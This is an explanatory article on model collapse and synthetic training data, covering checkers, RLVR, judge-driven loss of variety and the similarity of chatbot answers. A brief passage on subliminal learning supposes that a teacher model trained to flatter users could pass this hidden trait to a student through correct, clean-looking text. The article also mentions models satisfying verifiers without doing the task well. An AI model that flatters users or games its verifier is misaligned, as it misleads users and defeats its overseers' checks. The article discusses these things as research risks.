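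The team also trained two identical models on human text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents, and fine-tuned them briefly to answer questions. The SYNTH model beat both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. These margins are less impressive than they seem because both human-text models scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. They may not have had enough training to answer in the required format.

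Niklaus and colleagues got a very different result with an earlier release of SYNTH. Under their standard conditions, it scored 10.0, against 13.8 for DCLM, and came last among the four synthetic corpora they tested. Both results may be right, since the two teams used different tests and amounts of training, and the PleIAs models do badly on tests of broad web knowledge, which their corpus barely covers.

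SYNTH shows that a small model can become useful without training on any human documents, but not that human text is unnecessary, because human writing still shaped the synthetic data. The corpus starts from about 80 million tokens of articles, mostly Wikipedia pages that volunteers had marked as especially important. The generators are versions of Google's Gemma 3 and other models that had already learned from human text, fine-tuned on the output of an even more capable model.

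The source articles limit what the models can answer accurately. The team asked its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, about 500 subjects from the corpus and 600 missing from it. On subjects from the corpus, the model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the claims that the team could check were correct. On the missing subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and accuracy fell to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined only 7% of the time on the missing subjects and was 81% accurate.

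Refusing often is reasonable when a model lacks knowledge, and the team trained for this by having 20% of the requests call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. But OLMoE did not need to refuse as often, because its training data covered many more subjects. The SYNTH model never learned these subjects, so its lack of knowledge isn't collapse. Still, a developer who replaced most web text with rewrites of a few thousand approved articles would lose much of the tail of the distribution at once, even if later generations of models got no worse.

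### Later generations, larger models and rare cases

These experiments all cover a single round of training, and none of the teams used its new model to write the corpus for the next one. In the earlier toy model, where each generation adds an error e to what it inherits, such an experiment can help estimate e but not how much of that error the next generation will keep.

Much depends on whether later models rewrite original text or earlier rewrites. Suppose each rewrite of the kettle post has a 90% chance of keeping the warning about the rubber seal. If every generation works from the original post, 90% of the rewrites contain the warning each time, but if every generation rewrites the previous rewrite, only 59% still contain it after five rounds and 12% after twenty. Developers usually start from stored web pages, which is closer to the first, safer case. But they move towards the second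 when they rewrite other models' reasoning, as was done for K2-Horizon, or use web pages without knowing that a chatbot wrote them.

Even when developers go back to the original, the generator can get worse. If it has learned from many cleaning guides that leave out the warning about the seal, it may keep that warning only 80% of the time. Developers using generators such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are probably already some way into a chain of models that learn from earlier models' output. Nobody has measured how faithfully successive generators preserve rare details.

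Small experiments can also mislead developers about large models. The K2-Horizon team compared three candidate mixtures by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each. The mixture with the most instruction-style text and the least web text had the highest average score, 40.5, against 36.6 for the one with the most web text. The team then used the losses of many small models to predict the scores of a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. At that size, the web-heavy mixture was predicted to score higher than the instruction-heavy one, 57.4 against 55.1, and the team chose it. The team did not train the alternative at full size, so the reversal remains a prediction.

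Kang and colleagues similarly expect, based on their fitted curves, that larger models will tolerate a high share of synthetic text less well, and that rewritten text alone will fall behind web text as models grow. The gains in the FinePhrase study did persist in models with up to 6.2 billion parameters, but these were trained on only about a thousandth as much text as K2-Horizon.

Average scores are weak evidence about level B, which concerns rare cases and variety. Kang and colleagues found that web pages covered a wider range of words than the synthetic texts, and that loss was higher on test passages with words that were rare or missing in training. But models trained on mixtures containing rewrites had a lower average loss than models trained on web text alone. None of the comparisons measured rare facts or minority dialects separately.

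Rephrasing can also make test scores less trustworthy, because generated text that happens to resemble a test can raise a score without making the model more capable. The K2-Horizon team searched its corpus for test questions and removed the matches, but notes that its method can't find paraphrased or translated questions. Droste and colleagues deliberately included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests in the later training of Soofi S, and disclosed that four of these sources were contaminated.

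All these numbers come from open projects. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose how much synthetic text they use. Their mixtures may differ considerably from K2-Horizon's because they have material that open developers lack, including licensed archives and conversations with their own users.

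## What checking and selecting synthetic data can prevent

The third premise also covers synthetic data with no human source, if it passes a check. In nearly all the chains of models described so far, each model learned from its predecessor's unfiltered output, so those experiments are a poor guide to what happens when developers test the output and discard much of it.

A model that trains on its own unselected output gets only what it had already learned, plus some random error. Checking the output can add information that the model's own probabilities did not contain, such as the fact that a program fails a unit test. The checker doesn't have to be able to write programs, because judging an answer often takes less knowledge than finding one. But it adds nothing if it only repeats the generator's own assessments.

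*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small model often produced a good answer without rating it most probable. The model was trained to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard problem in linear algebra, and produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The candidate it rated most probable was within 1% of the truth 19% of the time, but at least one of the 50 was that close 60% of the time.

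### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A checker that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones lets through 570 correct and 40 wrong answers, so about 93% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker instead accepted 50% of the wrong answers, 200 of them would get through, and only about 74% of the accepted answers would be correct.

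The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of correct answers per wrong one:

odds after checking = odds before × (share of correct answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The odds that an answer is right start at 1.5. The strict checker multiplies them by 9.5 and the lenient one by 1.9. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds for accepted answers unchanged, however many answers it rejects.

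The result also depends on how hard the questions are. If the model gets only 5% right, the strict checker accepts about 48 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted data are wrong. Unless the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, checking is least effective on hard questions, where developers most need new training data.

Checking helps less the second time, because the next model learns the errors that the checker missed. Suppose this model learns from the strict checker's output and is right 93% of the time. If its errors were as easy to catch as the first model's, a second round would produce data that are over 99% correct. But if the checker misses all of them again and still rejects 5% of the correct answers, the correct share falls by about 0.3 percentage points.

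### How good a checker has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out a condition for a simple case, in which a model sorts examples into two classes and a generator supplies the labels, some of them wrong. A checker then keeps or discards each labelled example, and a new model trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate as long as the generator's error rate stays below

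breakdown point = 1 ÷ (1 + share of wrong labels accepted ÷ share of correct labels accepted)

At the breakdown point, the accepted data contain as many wrong labels as correct ones. Above it, the new model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Without a checker, the breakdown point comes when 50% of the synthetic labels are wrong. The lenient checker from the example raises it to about 66%, and the strict one raises it to about 90%.

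By this standard, a generator that is wrong 40% of the time would not need a checker, since the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. Real errors usually do more harm than this suggests. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores the structure of a generator's mistakes. When a generator makes the same mistake consistently, there are no correct labels to outvote it.

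Even in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the results are less favorable when data are limited. With a fairly weak checker, a model trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than models trained on more. A developer with such a checker can therefore make its model worse by generating too much training data.

They also tested the condition on the eigenvalue task. The generator had learned from 200,000 correctly solved matrices, and they trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a check, the new models did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried imperfect checkers that accepted every answer within 1% of the truth and a chosen share of the others. The new models overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 65%, where the checker accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

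Feng and colleagues consider this close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. The match is loose, because the generator missed the 1% target about 80% of the time. So only about a third of the accepted answers met the target when the new models drew ahead. Many of the others were probably near misses, since two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth. Near misses are still useful for learning to calculate.

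The choice of checker mattered more for news summaries, which have no single correct version. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They built one training set from the eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on this set did better than one trained on every professional summary. But this check requires a human summary of each article, so developers can use it only when they already have human data to train on.

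In a more realistic test, a fine-tuned Llama 3 selected which of Llama 2's summaries to keep for training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Training on the summaries that Llama 2 itself rated most probable worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that these summaries were easy to learn from, and that the model also gained from articles it had not seen before. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a good judge of a weaker model's work. This matters for developers who, like Nvidia, use models to rank most of their alignment data.

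### Many rounds with the same checker

Yi and colleagues studied what an imperfect checker does over many rounds, using linear regression as in the rent example. Their checker has its own estimate of the weights and accepts a synthetic rent if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

Each round pulls the model towards the checker's estimate. With a constant ρ between 0 and 1 and k rounds, and leaving out sampling noise, they proved that

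squared distance from the checker's estimate ≤ ρ^(2k) × squared distance at the start

The noise also vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. In the long run, the original human data no longer matter, and the model converges on the checker's estimate. If that estimate is correct, the model converges on the truth, which accumulation alone cannot achieve with synthetic rents. If the checker gives floor area slightly too much weight, the model improves at first, because the check removes random error, and then levels off or gets worse as it picks up the checker's bias. A stricter threshold makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

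A checker can improve an image generator that trains on its own output. Yi and colleagues first trained a generator on only 500 real handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a checker then picked the most realistic 10% of the generator's output, and the generator trained on those images. It reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, while an identical generator trained on 60,000 real digits scored 17.6. Without the checker, the images degraded severely.

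The best checker, however, had learned from all 60,000 real digits, and its decisions to accept or reject images passed some of that information to the generator. Checkers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator levelled off early or got worse. Human data were therefore still needed, though to train the checker rather than the generator. Yi and colleagues also suspect that the checker disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were hardest to generate, which would remove part of the tail.

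How much data each round adds also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when a reward model selected the same amount of data in every round, performance rose and then fell. When the amount grew from round to round, performance mostly kept rising. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trained filter that could prevent drift without growing amounts of data. However, the paper demonstrates the filter on simple distributions, and the filter first needs examples that someone or something has labelled as good.

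### Learning from attempts that pass a test

Developers now apply this idea on a large scale in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems with a known answer or a set of tests so that a program can act as the verifier. The program scores each of the model's attempts, typically eight or sixteen per problem, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. After each update, the model writes new attempts.

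The model generates all the text in this loop, and each batch is new, so without the scores the loop would be pure replacement. The scores make the loop different because they depend on the problem, not on the probability the model assigns to the text.

Mathematics and programming suit RLVR because a program can check millions of attempts by the same standard, using little compute. The answer key doesn't depend on the model's outputs, so it doesn't change when the model does. Incorrect code is also unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

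In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and the check then rewards that reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the successful attempts at 25 school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one attempt was sound throughout. The model could therefore solve those 24, but some of its other correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

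Developers are extending the method to tasks where success is harder to define than in arithmetic. *K2-Horizon* describes training separate versions of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. Each version acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. Because success is harder to define in these tasks, a model has more ways to satisfy the verifier without doing the job well.

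### When the judge's taste becomes the target

A program can't grade advice on whether to confront a brother about a debt, so the checker has to be a person, a model acting as judge, or a reward model that generalises from a limited number of human judgements. All three are biased towards features that have little to do with whether the advice is good, such as length or caution.

Such a preference can be harmless in one round and grow large over many. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a judge picks the best of several outputs and the next model trains only on the picks. If the judge chooses from a very large number of outputs each time, one round changes the probability of every output by the rule

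new probability = old probability × e^score ÷ average of e^score

where the score measures how much the judge likes the output. Suppose half of a model's answers are frank and half are cautious, and the judge prefers the cautious one in 55% of direct comparisons. One round increases the cautious share to 55%. After ten rounds it is 88%, and after twenty it is 98%. Choosing from fewer outputs slows this down but leads to the same place.

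Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score rises in every round, by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary. But each round also reduces that variation, until the model produces only outputs with the highest score the first model could reach.

The theorem assumes that every model learns its training data perfectly. The loss of variety therefore doesn't come from sampling error or an overly simple model, so neither more data nor a bigger model would prevent it. The judge's scores don't reveal the loss either, because their average keeps going up. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Level A can appear safe on the judge's scores while level B fails.

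The same analysis applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model to score well with a reward model but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t, so the equivalent penalty after ten rounds is a tenth of the penalty after one.

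Adding human data in every round limits the damage by keeping the model within a certain distance of that data, and the model's average score still ends up higher than at the start. An experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows both effects. A generator trained on photographs of ten kinds of object produced more and more aeroplanes because selection favoured them. Mixing in real photographs brought the proportions back towards the original, but a small number of them was not enough when someone deliberately manipulated the selection.

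Using several judges is another remedy. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one judge chooses in some cases and a judge with different tastes chooses in the rest. If their tastes are far enough apart, the model settles on a lasting mixture of what each judge likes, roughly in proportion to how often each one chooses. This requires no human data. But the proof also requires that everything neither judge favours disappear, and it does so quickly. Two judges can therefore preserve two styles of advice, but a rare style that neither likes is lost just as surely as with one judge.

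Bringing people back to judge new answers helps only if their preferences stay independent of the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses the case where they don't, and warns that preferences can drift as variety collapses. For example, people who read chatbot prose every day may come to think it is good.

Most of this evidence consists of theorems and experiments with small image generators. It shows what repeated selection does if nothing counteracts it. Developers of commercial chatbots also change judges, add new human preferences and limit how far a model can shift in training, so we can't use this evidence to determine how far their chatbots have moved.

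### Whether reinforcement learning widens what a model can solve

In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, selection can make good answers more common, but it can't create an answer that the model had zero probability of writing. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether the same is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

They mostly measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

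pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all, within reason.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. Its pass@1 is 16%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If, after training, it solves the easier problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

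Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with RLVR solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR-trained counterpart. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, but teaches no fundamentally new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve, presumably because those solutions contained information the model lacked.

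*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts individual problems and finds that losses and gains nearly balance. A standard form of RLVR lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.

Coverage does not always shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RLVR on school mathematics. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still see this as sharpening existing ability, because the model could already solve nearly every problem at the start. They also found that the model's internal signals for reasoning errors got no clearer during training. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training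 and present at the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation of why the results conflict. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model favour a few solutions, which can reduce pass@256 on other problems. Most updates in ordinary RLVR go to such problems, so a falling average pass@256 can hide gains on others.

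Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a 7-billion-parameter model, going through a set of mathematics problems twenty times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, the share of problems on two difficult tests that the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems became unsolvable as training continued. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This suggests that the narrowing comes largely from how developers run RLVR, and that they could avoid much of it by stopping earlier or concentrating on unsolved problems.

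It is harder to tell whether the newly solved problems were beyond the model before training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to one in a hundred, it will probably succeed within 256 attempts and appear to have learned something new. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "can", since some researchers would say that a model can solve a problem at odds of one in a thousand and others would not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard RLVR has no correct solution to reinforce when every attempt fails. According to its title, a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

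The lost problems matter more to the forecast than that distinction. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that problems a model solves only occasionally are the ones where repeated attempts are worthwhile, so losing the ability to solve them does harm even if accuracy improves. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests. The loss could also affect later models. When a developer fine-tunes a base model on answers from an RLVR-trained one, as DeepSeek did for R1, those answers can't include solutions that the trained model no longer produces.

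All of these experiments were far smaller than a leading company's training runs. Yue and colleagues think that longer training and interaction with an environment might bring new abilities, so their result is not evidence of a permanent limit. But the experiments do show that a perfect check on correctness doesn't prevent a loss of variety.

### Which data a check makes safe

The third premise holds best for programs with good tests, mathematics problems with known answers, and formal proofs. In these cases, checking adds information that the model lacked, and the check stays the same from one generation to the next. Developers can expect such data to improve overall capability (level A) at a reasonable cost (level C). Level B is less certain because rare solutions can disappear while accuracy rises. Developers can measure this loss, though, and change how they train.

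For advice, tone and values, the premise holds only weakly, because the check these data pass may share the generator's biases or impose its own. Checking is safer when the judges differ from one another, people keep supplying new judgements, and human examples remain in the training mix. A second model's approval alone shouldn't count as a check in this argument. Llama 3 failed to choose useful summaries, which is a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

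Rephrased documents fall in between, since a checker can compare each one with its source. For example, it could detect that a rewritten post about a kettle leaves out the warning about the rubber seal.

The K2-Horizon team's concern that checks can reduce variety applies to all these kinds of data, because nearly all checkers judge one example at a time. A thousand correct solutions that use the same method would all pass, as would a thousand polite answers in the same voice. To find out what is missing, a developer has to compare the whole collection with something that still contains the rare cases.

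## Loss of variety and inherited traits

Most tests of a finished model, like most checks on its training data, evaluate answers one at a time and do not measure how much they differ. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the optimistic case, which is that the remaining losses are small or that developers notice them in time.

Suppose people ask a chatbot to name a bakery. It offers four names equally often, and customers rate each of them 7.9 out of 10. After further training it always offers the same name, which customers rate 8.0. The average rating has gone up, but every new bakery now has the same name. A common measure of variety would catch this:

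effective number of ideas = e^entropy, where entropy = −sum of (share × ln share)

Four equally common names give an effective number of 4, and a single name gives 1. If one name makes up 90% of the answers and another makes up 10%, the effective number is about 1.4, because the second name appears much less often.

### How alike chatbots' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of models' answers to open-ended requests. The team collected about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The team converted the answers into lists of numbers, as Gu and colleagues did, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

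When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a line of iPhone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

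Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. (Rylan Schaeffer also led the review that found eight definitions of collapse.) Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

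For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, for example one that called time a river and one that called it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore accounts for much of the measured sameness, but not all of it.

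The river metaphor does dominate models' answers about time. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. Some of the newer models offered several metaphors at once, which makes the answers look more varied than they are. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share was 85%, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics the researchers tried.

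None of this shows that models are less varied than people. The river has been a standard metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people choose it. A single survey also cannot show whether the answers are growing more alike, which level B (no growing loss on rare cases or in variety) depends on. The drop from 90.2% to 80.5% is not evidence of recovery, because the two sets of models came from different developers and received slightly different prompts.

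### Preference training or repeated training

Jiang and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not determine what caused the sameness. They list pre-training data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes.

Preference training can narrow a model's answers in a single generation, even if people wrote all the training data, because it magnifies any slight difference in the scores a reward model gives to equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence of such differences. They collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with the scores of reward models and judge models. The scores matched the human judgements less closely when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed about them. Some of this is unavoidable, since any two measures correlate less when the differences between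 answers are small. But when a reward model scores equally good answers far apart, training can push the model to stop giving the lower-scored one.

Repeated training on model output can narrow a model's answers even without preference training. Gu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained chains of OPT-125M models without a reward model or judge, so preference training can't explain the models' loss of variety. The loss of rare solutions during reinforcement learning, by contrast, occurs within a single model's training.

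A researcher would need four versions of one base model to separate the effects of synthetic data and preference training on the sameness of current chatbots. Two would learn from human examples and two from an earlier model's output, and one of each pair would then go through preference training with the same human judgements. Open projects such as Olmo 3 make part of this comparison feasible because outsiders can study the data and models from separate stages. Developers need to know which cause they are dealing with because fresh human text would not fix narrowing caused by a reward model, while facts missing from the training data would stay missing even with a better reward model.

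### Old knowledge fades while the total rises

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reported on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that offers a remedy for collapse. The study's method and main figure match those of *ForTIFAI*, a preprint by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025). The preprint involves no preference training, so it is evidence about repeated training alone.

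Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained two small models, a Llama and a Gemma with about a billion parameters each, in six stages. They divided a collection of human text into equal parts and trained on the first. Before each later stage, the latest model generated a new version of everything in the training set, and the team added another part of the human text. The human share fell from all of the training set to about a sixth. Each stage continued training the model from the previous stage instead of restarting from a base model.

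With Wikipedia text, the Llama model's score on a grammar test fell from 75.1% to 63.3%, and its score on a test of everyday common sense fell from 58.5% to 45.7%. The team also wrote a test of factual knowledge. Each question offers a true and a false continuation of a passage, and the model gets a point if it assigns the true one a higher probability. The total score on this test rose from 64.0% to 69.2%, presumably because every stage brought new articles to learn from. This rise hid a loss of what the model had learned first. On questions about the first part of the collection, which the model had regenerated at every stage, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rounds of regeneration.

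Some of the decline in grammar and common sense may come from repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset, since every stage involved ten passes over the data.

The proposed remedy, truncated cross-entropy, changes what the model learns from each token:

loss for a token = 0 if the model gave it a probability above 0.9, and −ln(probability) otherwise

The second expression is the usual loss in language-model training. If the model gives "water" a probability of 97% after "equal parts of vinegar and", it learns nothing from that token. It learns only from less predictable ones, such as "rubber" in a warning about the seal. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues observed that a model is unusually confident about text it has written itself, so ignoring tokens it predicts confidently removes much of the influence of synthetic text without anyone having to identify it.

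According to Parker, the method lets models tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times higher before they collapse. The preprint's experiment instead measured how many stages it took for a model's accuracy on the first part to fall below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. This took about 1.3 stages with the ordinary loss and about three with the new one. The preprint's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times instead of 2.3.

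The other scores support the remedy less strongly. On average across the grammar, common-sense and knowledge tests, the Llama model trained with truncated cross-entropy on Wikipedia text was 1.9 points ahead after the first stage, when all the data were human, and 1.7 points ahead after the last. It was better throughout but declined just as much. With a mixed collection that included mathematics problems, the lead grew by less than a point. The choice of threshold also matters, because in the team's simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the narrowing but 0.80 could make the curve spread without limit.

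### Models that learn from one another

Developers rarely train only on their own models' output. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether several models trained on their combined output resist collapse longer than one model trained on its own output. They divided 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text among identical copies of OPT-125M and fine-tuned each copy on its share. In each round, the models wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models for the next round. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models over ten rounds and repeated the experiment with GPT-2.

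A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data, but its perplexity on human text then rose quickly. Sixteen models, each trained on a sixteenth of the data, started out poorly but improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest perplexity. When Hodel and West ran OPT-125M for twenty rounds, the best number of models was higher than four. The contrast between few and many models was stronger at 350 million parameters, because setups with only one or two models collapsed more severely.

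The results favour several distinct models over one dominant model, but the experiment also changed how much each model trained. Total computing stayed the same, so each of the sixteen models made only about a sixteenth as many updates per round as the single model did. Less training on flawed text would slow the damage even if the models did not correct one another's errors. Perplexity is also weak evidence of whether the group preserved rare facts or produced more varied text.

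*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines which arrangements of models are safe from collapse in principle. It represents models as points, with an arrow from each model to any model that learns from it. Sources of human data and models that no longer change are points with no incoming arrows. The paper counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data.

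Suppose four developers train models repeatedly. Ada trains hers on an archive of human text, and Ben trains his only on the output of Ada's model. Cleo trains hers only on its own output, while Dan trains his on both the archive and the output of Cleo's model. Under the theory's conditions, Ada's and Ben's models avoid collapse, even though Ben's is never trained directly on human text. Cleo's model collapses because nothing connects it to a stable source. Dan's also collapses, despite its access to the archive, because it keeps being trained on the growing errors in Cleo's output.

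This result holds for any number of rounds. Wu and colleagues proved it for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a broad class of statistical models. The theory assumes that every model is trained to learn the same distribution, which isn't true of models from companies with different products. It also doesn't address the gaps in a stable but incomplete source. For example, a frozen chatbot with no information about rubber seals won't get worse, but later models can't learn about the seals from it.

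For pre-training, the condition looks easy to meet, because large developers include stored human text, as do the developers whose models they learn from. Post-training is harder to judge, since much of the outside feedback consists of scores rather than text. Models that avoid collapse can still become more alike. Earlier theoretical work by Vu and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, suggests that when models all learn from one another, the exchange can improve them while making them behave more alike.

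### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A model can also inherit a trait from text that gives no hint of it. In experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers fine-tuned or instructed a reference model to prefer owls. This teacher model then generated text unrelated to owls. The researchers filtered the text for correct format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the reference model, the student, on it. The student came to prefer owls too, as Xie and Hu describe in their review. The effect also occurred with images, code and written-out reasoning.

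It disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different reference models. This is the most important limit on the finding, and a simplified calculation suggests a reason for it. Suppose that learning to like owls changed the teacher's parameters slightly, and that the student, starting from the same point, takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's output on unrelated prompts. If the error is the squared difference between their outputs, then

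overlap between the two parameter changes = step size × (difference in their outputs)²

The overlap is the sum of the two changes multiplied parameter by parameter. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall. If their outputs differ at all, the student moves at least partly in the direction that made the teacher like owls. The subject of the prompts does not appear in the formula. If the two models had started from different parameters, the same change could have a different effect in each, and we would have no reason to expect the student to pick up the trait. Real training takes many steps and uses sampled text, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism.

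Developers of alignment data often meet the condition that the teacher and student share a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1. If such a teacher had learned to flatter users, its solutions to mathematics problems might pass some of that tendency to the student, even though every solution was correct and contained no flattery. A verifier that checks the final answer would accept them all, and a person reading them would find nothing wrong.

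Inheriting a trait is different from model collapse. Xie and Hu point out that an inherited trait can be harmless or even useful, whereas collapse always makes a model worse. The trait also comes from an outside intervention on the teacher, and it passes to the student in a single round of training instead of building up over many. A student can therefore score as well as ever on mathematics and programming while behaving worse towards users. Levels A, B and C of the forecast could all hold while synthetic data spread a behavioural fault from model to model. Xie and Hu say it is still unknown whether such traits persist through several generations.

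Using a teacher model from another company avoids most of the known risk of subliminal learning, because the teacher and student do not share a base model. The student can still copy habits that are visible in the text, such as a favourite phrase or a tendency to refuse. To detect a hidden trait, developers have to test the student's behaviour directly, and they can only test for traits they have thought of.

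### Ways to restore variety

The defence of the fourth premise is that lost variety can often be recovered. Models still occasionally produce unusual answers, and several methods can draw them out.

Varying the prompts is the least expensive way to make synthetic data more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five other wordings, across 12 topics and 15 models. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery increased variety the most. It raised the effective rank of the answers, which is roughly the number of different directions in which their meanings vary, from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 for all models together.

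The variety of ideas increased less. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, but the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the new metaphors. Better prompts can clearly make a developer's synthetic data less repetitive in wording, but the evidence that they broaden its content is weaker.

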